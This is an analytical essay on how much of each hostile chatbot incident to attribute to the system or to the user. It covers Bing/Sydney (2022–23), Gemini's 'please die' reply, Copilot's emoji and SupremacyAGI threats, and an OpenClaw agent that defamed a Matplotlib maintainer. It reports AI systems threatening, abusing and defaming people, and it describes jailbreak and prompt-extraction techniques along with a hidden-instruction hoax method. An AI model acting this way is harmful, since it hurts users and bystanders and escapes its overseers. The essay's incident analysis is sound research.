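Roose admits that he pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" to test what it was allowed to say, and that most people would use it for simpler things. Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. Scott thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed, and added that a model moves further from reality the more a user tries to "tease it down a hallucinatory path". That description fits Roose's questions about the shadow self, but not his request to talk about films.

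Microsoft gave a fuller explanation in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. GeekWire dates the post to the Wednesday night, before Roose's article appeared, but Scott had spoken to Roose that day, and the post mentions that some sessions lasted two hours.

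The post gives two causes. Long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the tone of the questions. The tone explanation fits the first half of Roose's conversation, when he asked intimate questions and got intimate answers, but in the second half he was polite and uneasy while the replies became more passionate. Confusion also fits poorly, because the chatbot often began by accurately restating his latest request, and it did name some programming languages before returning to the subject of love.

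Later that week Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explains that the software had to clear the conversation after each session so that the model "won’t get confused". Under this limit, Roose's chat would have ended with his request to see the rules, ten messages before he mentioned Jung.

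The limit made little difference to most users. A Microsoft spokesperson told My TechDecisions, a technology trade publication, that 90 per cent of chats had fewer than 15 messages and under 1 per cent had 55 or more. Roose's chat was therefore very unusual, which is a reason to expect few similar incidents but not evidence of whether he or the system caused this one.

The limit on session length would have helped whether the trouble came from provocation or from length alone, because a short session also leaves less room for probing. A company that did not know the cause therefore had good reason to choose it. Microsoft's explanation does suggest a cause in the system, since it cited the model's confusion rather than users' conduct and applied the limit to everyone, however innocent their questions. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) reports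 that Microsoft also restricted conversations about feelings, a more direct response to questions like Roose's.

Microsoft's next repair, in late February, added tags that let the model tell the parts of a conversation apart. According to gHacks, the earlier version had sometimes confused the user's text with its own. No user could have caused or fixed that fault. It might help explain why the chatbot kept repeating Roose's sentences with the speakers swapped, as when he promised that he was not in love with it and it promised that he was, though models can also copy phrasing without confusing who wrote it.

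Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who announced the tags, called them a prerequisite for raising the limit. By September 2023 the limit was 30 turns, and Search Engine Roundtable reported that he described it on X as mostly a way to slow down bots. Under that limit, Roose's conversation would have included the whole shadow-self episode and ended just as he and the chatbot agreed to be friends. Microsoft apparently no longer considered conversations of that length dangerous in themselves.

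Microsoft also changed its public account. *The new Bing* (2023), a description of its safety measures last updated that April, lists the turn limit under "conversational drift". That passage attributes replies in the wrong tone to very long sessions and no longer mentions provocation.

### Two parts under one code

The AI Incident Database files Roose's report under *Incident 477*, which describes a chatbot that made up facts and emulated emotions "through an unintended persona" in long conversations. The entry groups six reports, including one about Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who received a menacing answer when he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. A classifying program gave the whole entry one set of codes, which listed AI as the main cause, the outcome as unintentional, and the risk as "overreliance and unsafe use", a category that focuses on the user's behaviour.

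"AI" is a fair code for the cause of the chatbot's declaration of love and its persistence. It is incomplete for the shadow self, because Roose introduced the idea, asked for unfiltered answers and reworded a question to get past a filter. Coding a human as the main cause, as the database did for the flirtatious Dan of 2024, would also be wrong, because it would attribute to Roose advances that he spent at least 15 minutes trying to stop.

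A more useful record would divide the conversation by message. Roose elicited the shadow self and the quarrel over it, which run from the 15th message to the 28th. He did not request the declarations of love in the 44th to 58th replies. The exchanges about engineers and secrets fall somewhere between elicited and unprompted, since each side kept giving the other material to build on.

Even with this division, the first part may have influenced the second, because the model was still continuing a text full of confessions, grievances and promises of friendship, much of which Roose had written or encouraged. For each harmful reply, a coder could record whether the user had just asked for it and which earlier messages might have made it more likely. For the declaration of love, the coder would record that no request immediately preceded it and list the earlier messages, though nobody has measured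 their effect.

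## Hostile replies nobody asked for: Bing in 2022 and 2023, Gemini in 2024

Roose spent much of his evening with Bing's chatbot asking about its hidden side. Other people received abuse or threats after simpler requests, such as for a film time or the answers to a quiz. None of them had asked the chatbot to play a character, but most had written something, in the chat or elsewhere, that could have helped cause the reply.

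### A complaint before the launch

On 23 November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft launched the new Bing, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named "Sidney". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports Gupta's complaint that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and called the user "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the user delusional or paranoid.

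Gupta provoked the chatbot somewhat but did not ask for insults. gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* reports that Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia (gHacks' spelling) was better. The published screenshot begins later, when Gupta asked to talk to the chatbot's creator, so Gupta is the only source for how the quarrel began. The chatbot claimed that its creator was busy exposing Sophia and saving the world, and it became ruder each time Gupta mentioned reporting it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* adds that Gupta grew more aggressive and swore at the chatbot, and criticises both Gupta and Microsoft.

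Microsoft's later explanation, that the model sometimes reflects a user's tone, fits this chat fairly well. Unless training prevents it, a language model is likely to continue an insult with another insult. The user's tone does not explain the battle with Sophia, or why the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted by Willison (2023).

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did not comment on them, but it confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020. The date of Gupta's post is better evidence of authenticity, because the post appeared before the Bing stories of the following February and so could not have copied their style. Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it*, traced the thread to Microsoft's own website and found a similar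 example there from 5 December.

The complaint seems to have gone nowhere. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that a puzzled customer service representative asked whether it concerned Bing. In February, Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Although Gupta swore, the complaint was still a useful warning, because it described a way of arguing that other users soon encountered without swearing.

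### A quarrel over the year

On 12 February 2023, the Reddit user Curious_Evolver asked Bing where the new Avatar film was showing. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, reports that the user was looking for a cinema in Blackpool, England. Bing answered that the film would not come out until December 2022. It then gave the correct current date, but when the user pointed out that December 2022 had passed, it replied that the year was 2022.

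Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces the main exchanges that followed. The user mentioned that their phone showed 2023, and Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. After two more corrections, Bing accused the user of wasting its time. The user asked why it sounded aggressive, offered to give reasons, said they meant well and asked how to win its trust. Bing's last reply demanded that the user apologise, drop the argument or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

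The user's corrections helped cause Bing's hostile replies. If the user had accepted that it was 2022, there would have been no argument, so the corrections count as elicitation, however innocent. But Bing made the original mistake, and nobody can use a search engine sensibly without sometimes disputing what it says. It would be perverse to attribute less of the hostility to the system because the user was right about the date.

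Bing's replies became harsher even as the user became more conciliatory, so they did not reflect the user's tone. Bing's own earlier replies are a more likely influence, since each of the last three contained the sentence "You have not been a good user". As in Roose's chat, each repetition probably increased the chance of another.

Microsoft's instructions required Bing to suggest the user's next message after every reply, so the software put a button beneath the ultimatum that let the user admit to being wrong and apologise.

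Willison considered whether the screenshots were a prank, but he thought they were genuine because they resembled other people's screenshots and the user's posting history looked normal. When Pringle showed Microsoft the replies, a spokesperson did not dispute them and said the system might make mistakes during the preview.

Gupta and Curious_Evolver behaved quite differently, yet Bing scolded them in similar terms and complained to both about wasted time. Willison observed that Bing had produced a far wider range of strange replies in a few days than ChatGPT had since its release. He guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, while OpenAI had used extensive training with human feedback. The guess may be wrong, and people post only their most striking screenshots, but the comparison suggests that the scolding manner came largely from Bing rather than from its users.

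### Marvin von Hagen's published rules

Marvin von Hagen, the German student mentioned in the same incident record as Roose, had done more that might provoke a hostile reply from Bing. In early February 2023 he obtained its hidden instructions by pretending to be an OpenAI developer, and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), he asked Bing what it knew about him after joking with friends about what AIs thought of them.

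Bing listed some public details about von Hagen and called him talented, but also a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It added that it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him. Willison prints a harsher reply to a longer question, in which von Hagen also asked whether it was more important to Bing to protect its rules from him or not to harm him. Bing answered that its rules were more important, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. Von Hagen's tweet, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*, quotes phrases from both replies.

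Most of the harsher reply can be traced to a likely source. The chatbot did not remember him from the earlier conversation, but before replying, it searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its answer mentioned his tweet about the rules. The search had added something he did days earlier to the text the model was continuing.

| Part of the harsher reply | Likely source |
|---|---|
| His studies, his followers and his tweet about the rules | Bing's web search |
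| The description of the rules as "confidential and permanent" | Microsoft's instructions |
| The choice between the rules and not harming him | Von Hagen's question |
| Putting the rules first and threatening to report him | The model |

A user's earlier conduct can therefore help cause a reply, but only if something carries it into the conversation, such as a search or a memory feature. Microsoft had built that connection into Bing. The dishonesty of von Hagen's trick probably made little difference. If a journalist had obtained the same rules honestly and published them, a search for the journalist's name would have turned up much the same material. A coder who attributed less of the threat to Bing because von Hagen had "hacked" it would be assigning blame rather than identifying causes.

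His question about harm offered Bing two answers, one of them hostile, and Bing gave the hostile one. The question counts as probing, though he didn't ask for a threat. His simpler question about what Bing knew of him is closer to ordinary use, so Bing's milder reply to it is better evidence of unprompted hostility. Someone could have tested how much his history mattered by asking the same questions under the name of a person who had never written about Bing.

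Incident 503 also covers Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. Time reports that Bing told him it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the message while he was recording his screen. The article quotes none of Lazar's messages to Bing, so a coder cannot tell where the threat falls between a requested persona and unprompted hostility.

### Twenty prompts about ageing

Both sides of the Gemini conversation are public. Vidhay Reddy, the 29-year-old Michigan student, was working beside his sister Sumedha when Gemini told him to die. Information Age's *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student* reports that she posted about it on Reddit with a link to the chat on Google's website. The shared chat, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), has a publication date of 13 November and contains 20 prompts.

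The student first asked Gemini how older adults can make their income last and what social workers can do about it. He also asked about financial exploitation, self-esteem, memory and the prevention of elder abuse. In several prompts, he told Gemini to turn its answers into paragraphs or add to them. From the ninth prompt on, he also pasted in quiz questions, some with their numbers still attached. Gemini answered seven quiz prompts without objecting, though it got at least one answer wrong. Three of the seven were true-or-false questions in almost the same form as the last prompt.

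| Prompt | What the student pasted | Gemini's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A statement about income support | "False", with an explanation |
| 15 | A statement about abuse by paid carers | "False", with an explanation |
| 17 | A statement about cognitive capacity | "True", with an explanation |
| 20 | Two statements, with the word "Listen" and several blank lines between them | The threat |

One statement in the last prompt was that nearly 10 million American children live in households headed by a grandparent, about 20 per cent of them without their parents. The other was that people's social networks expand as they begin to age. Neither had anything to do with threats, and Gemini's reply did not address them. It opened with "This is for you, human", told the student that he was not special, important or needed, called him a waste of resources and a stain on the universe, and twice asked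 him to die.

Reddy said in CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"* that he had used Gemini several times before without trouble and had been asking how to help elderly people. He did not mention the quiz in the remarks CBS quoted, but the transcript supports his main point that nothing he asked warranted the reply.

Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had broken its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. "Non-sensical" is an odd description, because the message is clearly abusive even though it makes no sense as an answer to a quiz. In another statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google called the reply an apparently isolated incident and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat while it investigated.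 Google did not say in either statement what caused the reply.

### Hidden instructions or an edited chat

Some readers suspected that the student had secretly told Gemini what to write. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* describes two ways he could have done this. He might have used a Gem, a version of Gemini that a user sets up with standing instructions, or Gemini might have read a Google Docs file that the shared chat did not display. He could also have given instructions in the chat and removed them before sharing it.

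Giuseppe Liguori, a co-founder of the search-marketing software company SEOZoom, tested the third. According to SEOZoom's *Gemini AI*, he told Gemini to give absurd answers in an aggressive tone, then used a bug to delete those instructions from the chat he shared. In the remaining chat, Gemini named Pippo Baudo, an Italian television presenter, as president of Italy and wished death on human beings. If his account is right, a public Gemini chat could look complete even after the user's instructions had been deleted.

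This is the best argument for a hoax, and the transcript doesn't rule it out. Every prompt in Reddy's chat has a reply, but deleting a whole exchange might not have left a gap. Liguori also argues that such a hostile message was very unlikely without precise instructions. Bing's quarrel over the film is evidence against that claim, although Bing was a different system and, unlike Gemini, was already arguing with the user.

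Google's response makes a hoax somewhat less likely. The company could see the account's activity and had an interest in saying that a user had staged the threat, but it blamed the model. However, Google might have avoided publicly accusing a frightened student whatever it found, and it did not answer when CBS News asked whether someone could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

The simplest editing theory, that someone altered the reply in a screenshot, is much weaker because Google's own website displayed the message and Google acknowledged it as Gemini's. The only question still open is whether context is missing.

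As with DAN, the developer would still be partly responsible for the incident even if hidden instructions were proven. Google told CBS News that Gemini has safety filters against violent and disrespectful discussions, but the filters did not block a message telling the user to die.

### Garbled text, abuse and chance

Other explanations look for a cause in the visible text. Killian, in *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’*, rightly calls the last prompt confusing. It contains no instruction, and the word "Listen", probably the label of a button for hearing the question read aloud, sits on its own line, where it looks like the start of a speech to someone. The three earlier true-or-false prompts had no such fragment and received ordinary answers. This makes the garbled text a plausible cause, but one different outcome proves little because the software draws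 each reply partly at random.

The subject may have mattered too. In *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that Gemini was giving an example of the verbal abuse described in the quiz. Another thought the chat resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI snaps after too many repetitive questions. The transcript offers some support for both ideas. Three quiz prompts listed harassment and verbal intimidation among their options, and the 12th prompt defined emotional abuse as "insulting, humiliating, or threatening". The 12th prompt also included pasted text in which an AI said it could not feel emotions.

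However, the last prompt mentions neither abuse nor AI, and nothing in the reply marks it as an example. Almost any long conversation would contain some words that seem, in hindsight, to lead up to what happened.

A poster in the Google developer forum thread *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."* argued that Gemini had recognised cheating and responded appropriately. Gemini had already helped with seven quiz prompts, so recognising a quiz cannot fully explain the reply. Whether the student was to blame is a separate question, and even if he deserved a rebuke, telling him to die would not have been a suitable response.

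Chance could also produce a threat like this. If each of N replies has a probability p of being such a threat, the expected number of threats is N × p. With invented figures of 100 million replies a day and one threat per billion replies, users would see one about every ten days. The public hears about the threat and not the other replies, so a single famous case is compatible with a very low rate.

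Chance and garbled text could both have contributed to the threat. Suppose the garbled text raised the probability of a threat from one in ten billion to one in a million, a 10,000-fold increase. Someone who sent the same prompt 100 times would still almost certainly get no threat. Failing to reproduce the threat therefore doesn't show that the garbled text had no effect.

PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes users who continued the shared conversation on 15 November and reported further hostility. When one of them typed that they did not want to die, Gemini produced drafts insisting that their death would be best for everyone. These drafts are poor evidence about the first threat, because the model was continuing a conversation that already contained it.

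Another user claimed that hostile replies came "pretty often" when the message ended with one extra space, and that waiting or switching accounts stopped them. An extra space can affect the reply because it may change how the software divides the text into tokens. The article does not make clear whether this user was repeating the last homework prompt or adding to the chat after the threat. If the user was repeating the prompt and the claim is true, it would be evidence against both a hoax and a one-in-a-billion accident. PPC Land calls the behaviour independently verified, but relies on social media posts.

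### What Google's logs could settle

Anyone with a copy of the chat can check what the student visibly typed, how Gemini answered the earlier quiz questions and whether any prompt asked for abuse. In November 2024, outsiders could also have sent Gemini the last prompt many times, with and without the stray word, to estimate the word's effect. They would have needed the same version of the model, which MSPoweruser thought was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Google might already have changed something without their knowing.

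Google should be able to tell from its logs whether the user had deleted any exchanges, used a Gem or attached a file. The logs might also contain the system prompt, the exact characters of the last message and the safety filters' scores for the reply. With the full input and the original model, Google's engineers could have removed one element of the input at a time and measured how the probability of the threat changed. Only Google could search other users' chats for similar messages, and it would need to do so to support its description of the incident as isolated.

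### What "unprompted" means

The student did, of course, type a prompt. Calling the threat "unprompted" means only that he did not visibly ask for it, not that it had no cause in the input. For the input to have had no effect, the threat would have to be equally likely whatever he typed:

P(threat | x) = P(threat) for every input x.

A stray word, a list of kinds of abuse or the length of the chat could have made the language model more likely to produce a threat, even if the user had expressed no wish for one.

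PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* describes a later episode in which a user wanted Gemini to fix a coding bug. After repeated failures, Gemini announced a mental breakdown and wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. It aimed the abuse at itself, so this was not hostility towards a user. Nobody had asked for the abuse, but the growing record of failed attempts is a plausible cause.

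Finding a trigger in the user's input should not by itself lower the attribution to the system. Developers have to expect students to paste untidy text from web pages and programmers to ask for help with stubborn bugs. If a stray "Listen" did set off Gemini's threat, we would know more precisely what the fault was, but it still wouldn't be the student's. If evidence showed that he had hidden a request, the case would belong with user-elicited personas such as DAN. Until such evidence appears, a coder can record that no request is visible and that the cause within the input is unknown.

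## Two disputed cases: Microsoft Copilot in 2024 and the Matplotlib agent in 2026

Google did not publicly accuse the student of provoking Gemini's threat. By contrast, when people posted cruel and threatening replies from Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot, nine months earlier, in February 2024, Microsoft said that users had written their prompts to produce such replies. At least one user denied it. A similar dispute began in February 2026, after an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib volunteer who had rejected its code. In that case, suspicion fell on the agent's owner, whom Shambaugh had never dealt with.

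### Microsoft's explanation and Fraser's denial

*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes three of the exchanges. A Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, used several more and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. It accused another user of lying and asked them not to contact it again. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should end his life. Copilot told him not to, then suggested in the same reply that he might have nothing to live for.

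Microsoft said it had investigated the reports and strengthened its filters. It blamed "a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and said people would not see such replies when using Copilot as intended. Fraser replied that there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had done. The user who mentioned PTSD did not immediately respond to Davalos and Bass.

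The company's description fits one group of replies well. According to The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024), some users told Copilot that its name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required everyone to worship it. When one of them declined to worship it, Copilot threatened to hunt that user down with drones, robots and cyborgs. This is a requested persona, much like DAN. The users supplied the name and the supreme rank, and a reader would expect threats from such a character, even if nobody had asked for them specifically.

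Microsoft told the news site Futurism that the replies were "an exploit, not a feature". The Daily Dot prints this remark after describing both SupremacyAGI and the emoji exchange. But the two prompts had little in common, since the first asked Copilot to play a tyrant and the second asked it not to use emojis.

Fraser's chat partly supports each side. A reporter read all of it for Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*. Fraser sent more than two dozen questions on assorted topics in a single message, apparently to confuse Copilot. He also wrote as if Copilot had already said it considered itself the Joker, the Batman villain, although he had never asked about the character. This was at least a leading question, and it probably explains why Copilot called itself the Joker.

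It does not explain how the chat began. Fraser first asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they gave him panic attacks, and it put emojis in all six of its replies. In one reply it claimed to be a human prankster and called his phobia hilarious. So Fraser's denial holds for his opening request but not for everything he wrote. Gizmodo does not report when in the chat he asked his question about suicide. If he asked it after introducing the Joker, the mocking half of the answer may have continued a character he had helped create.

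### Twenty attempts with the emoji request

Jacob Roach of Digital Trends reported in *‘Take this as a threat’* that he had assumed the Reddit screenshots were fake until he tried the request himself. He tried at least 20 times with different wordings, using Copilot's informal "Creative" mode, which uses many emojis anyway. Copilot usually began by promising to leave emojis out. Sometimes it kept the promise, then ended the conversation and asked for a new topic. At other times it included an emoji at the end of the first paragraph, and the reply got worse from there. In one reply Copilot asked him to take the message as a threat, and in another it called itself his tormentor.

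Roach's observation separates two steps that a single screenshot runs together. If x is the user's request, S the slip and H a hostile reply, then

P(H | x) = P(S | x) · P(H | x, S) + P(not S | x) · P(H | x, not S).

The second product was apparently close to zero in his attempts, because the replies turned hostile only after a slip. He does not report how many attempts ended each way, so nobody can estimate the other terms, but the pattern suggests that the request led to hostility mainly through Copilot's failure to carry it out.

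This is plausible because a language model continues the text so far. Once the emoji was in the text, the model had to continue a passage in which a helper had just hurt someone it had promised to protect. An apology and a villain's confession are both likely continuations, but each further emoji would have made the apology less convincing.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Roach wrote only that emojis caused him "great distress", Copilot still used them but stayed more apologetic. Mentions of PTSD and seizures seemed to bring on the darker replies. In the original Reddit message, the user went further and wrote that a specific number of emojis would kill them. Copilot's reply counted up to that number, begged the user not to die and then said it was joking. The user had in effect outlined a cruel joke, and had also used emojis in the message. That prompt and the Reddit post's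 title, which described the user as messing around with it, are better evidence for Microsoft than anything in its own statement.

### Was it provocation?

One way to judge a prompt is to ask what would have happened if Copilot had simply done as the user asked.

| What the user wrote | Result of doing as asked | What Copilot did |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot is SupremacyAGI, and everyone must worship it | A reply from an imperious ruler | Played the ruler and made threats |
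| Copilot has already said it is the Joker (Fraser) | A reply that accepts the role | Called itself the Joker |
| Please avoid emojis, which harm me | An ordinary reply without emojis | Used emojis, and in some replies insulted or threatened the user |
| Please avoid commas (Roach) | An ordinary reply without commas | Did surprisingly well, in Roach's judgement |

Copilot caused trouble in the SupremacyAGI case by doing what the user asked, but in the emoji case by doing what the user had asked it not to do. The emoji request still counts as user elicitation, as did correcting Bing about the year. But calling it provocation is a stretch, because the user neither insulted Copilot nor asked it to be cruel, and complying would have harmed nobody.

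Microsoft's phrase about bypassing safety systems is a poor description of a request to avoid emojis, because such a request contains nothing for a safety filter to block. Gizmodo points out that chatbots often struggle when told not to do something, but Copilot successfully avoided commas when asked. This suggests a narrower weakness, perhaps its strong habit of using emojis in Creative mode.

The best defense of Microsoft is that people copied the emoji request because they knew Copilot would fail. Roach calls his own attempts a form of prompt engineering and says that he and many of the Reddit users were trying to break the chatbot. Someone who sends a request hoping Copilot will ignore it is not a victim when it does, and replies collected this way can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users received them.

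Copilot received the same text whatever the sender's motives, so a person with a real condition who typed those words would have faced the same chance of abuse. Few such people would have said that a certain number of emojis could kill them, and it is fair to make some allowance for that. But Roach's milder wording also failed to keep emojis out, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public has to expect people to ask for formatting changes for health reasons. If the message was a hoax, that weakens the user's claim to sympathy more than it weakens the case for attributing the abuse to Copilot.

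The OECD's incident monitor has three entries on the February replies, all with AI-generated explanations that differ over the cause. *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) describes a malicious user with a crafted prompt, and treats the godlike persona and the PTSD exchange as one event. *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) attributes the replies to prompt injection but adds that at least one user reported harm without it. *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) attributes them to a malfunction or a failure of Copilot's guardrails. Each explanation has some support, but for different chats.

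### The attack on Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a charting library for the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it and review changes proposed by other programmers. After a surge of poor AI-written proposals, they began requiring that every new piece of code involve a human who understands it. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

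MJ Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people use to set up AI agents on their own computers, give them a personality and leave them to work. The agent answered Shambaugh with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented some invented details as fact. It later published an apology.

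The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on Shambaugh's own blog, describes the agent as trying to bully its way into widely used software by attacking a maintainer's reputation. Shambaugh already thought that probably no human had ordered it. Others were less sure. Willison (2026), in a note with the same title, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but an owner could also easily prompt one to. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that humans had often posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

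### The owner's account and the personality file

About a week after the attack, the owner came forward anonymously. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, they called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work, and had then mostly left it alone. Their messages were short, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually told it to respond without asking them.

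The owner denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials before and after it suggest that the owner left out a "not". After the attack drew criticism, the owner told the agent to act more professionally. They let it run for six more days and did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's apology, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

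They also shared the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a page of plain English that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. OpenClaw supplies a default version, which Shambaugh quotes. It opens by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot but is "becoming someone", and it advises the agent to have opinions and be resourceful before asking for help. MJ Rathbun's version instead called the agent a "scientific programming God" with *strong* opinions. New lines told it not to stand down when it was right, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and to champion free speech.

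The file also contained restraints. These included "charm over cruelty" and, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", instructions not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. Everything else was fair game, according to the next sentence.

Publishing the attack therefore broke one of the agent's instructions while following several others. The owner can fairly point to the prohibition, whereas the people who wrote DAN had none to point to. But the rule was brief and unexplained, and the rest of the file encouraged confrontation. A model that described Shambaugh's decision as discrimination could treat an attack on him as standing its ground.

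Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It had no elaborate role-play and none of the usual jailbreak techniques, yet the agent that used it had tried to ruin his reputation. This is some reason to attribute more of the attack to the system. However, he estimates that OpenClaw had already reached hundreds of thousands of computers, so, as with Gemini's threat, one famous case is compatible with a very low rate of such behavior.

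### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh's final post on The Shamblog sets out three explanations and gives each a probability.

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | Activity day and night, the owner's denial, the agent's apology and the absence of other attacks |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous and unverifiable owner who could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward |
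| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% | The lack of any earlier attack of this type, and an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity |

The most solid evidence is the account's activity record on GitHub, which hosts Matplotlib's code. The Shamblog reports that MJ Rathbun worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. The account also produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. This pattern makes a human impostor very unlikely.

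It does much less to clear the owner. An agent obeying an order would have left nearly the same trail as one acting alone. In terms of odds,

P(alone | log) / P(ordered | log) = [P(alone) / P(ordered)] × [P(log | alone) / P(log | ordered)],

and the last factor is close to 1. Shambaugh's ratio of 75 to 20, or almost four to one, must therefore rest on something else. The owner's word supports it, as does the behaviour of the agent, which apologised and attacked nobody else. He thinks a troll would have acted differently. That is reasonable, though a troll who was startled by the reaction might also have stopped.

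Some of the evidence that appears to confirm the owner's story is not independent of it. The agent wrote on GitHub that corrective guidance had come only after the attack, as the owner said. But in the same comment the agent appeared to say that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment. The personality file in the owner's statement matches one that the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacks the last few lines. But the owner had access to the agent's blog and could have arranged the match. A complete log of the messages between the owner and the agent would be much stronger evidence, but Shambaugh could examine only activity on GitHub.

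Shambaugh also considered whether the agent's owner had staged the incident for money, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. He thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely to have created it.

His figures are a victim's careful estimates, not measurements, and he had favoured the first explanation before the owner appeared. But they include the possibility of an order, which a single label would have hidden.

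### Who wrote the character

The 75 per cent covers two versions of events, which Shambaugh calls 1-A and 1-B. In 1-A, the owner wrote the combative file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In 1-B, the agent itself gradually rewrote the file. OpenClaw's default text encourages this by describing the file to the agent as "yours to evolve", and each edit becomes part of the character that makes the next one. Shambaugh describes the process as a random walk, steered by the starting text and by whatever the agent encountered.

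The file's wording gives some evidence of a human author and some of a model. "Your a scientific programming God!" has a spelling mistake that language models rarely make, and so does the line about free speech, where "amendment" has an extra m. Other lines read like a model's work. The owner said they could not tell when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed, and that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have picked up other agents' language. The misspelling makes this explanation less convincing for the free speech line than for the one about standing down. The file also required the agent to tell its user whenever it changed the text, so if the agent obeyed, the owner should have known about any changes it made.

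Shambaugh does not give separate odds for the two versions. He thinks the truth lies between them, with the owner writing some lines, the agent making some edits, and only loose supervision. Dated copies of the file would show who wrote which lines. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the owner came forward, but the owner shared only one version of it.

Shambaugh argues that easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether an owner orders it or an agent starts it on its own. He also argues that an owner's order would not excuse the system, because ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites. A reader of his blog objected that an owner would not have asked for a smear, only for an emotional reply to discrimination. This is a good objection, because a chatbot that refuses to write a smear might well write the emotional reply.

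Attribution depends heavily on who wrote the file. If the owner wrote "don't stand down", a human contributed one of the most likely causes of the attack. If the agent added it, the cause lies in the models and in software that let them rewrite their own instructions, although the owner still chose to run that software unattended. If the owner ordered the attack, the case would be closer to DAN, except that the target was a real person.

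### A standing character and a bystander

In a chat, a coder can usually compare a reply with the user message that prompted it. No known message from the owner prompted the attack in this way. The personality file is closer to a system prompt, because it described how the agent should behave towards anyone and was in place before Shambaugh had done anything.

A DAN user supplies both the character and the question. In the Matplotlib case, the owner supplied at least some of the character, the situation arose from the exchange on GitHub, and the agent's own earlier output may have become part of the character. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single provider could see everything the agent did.

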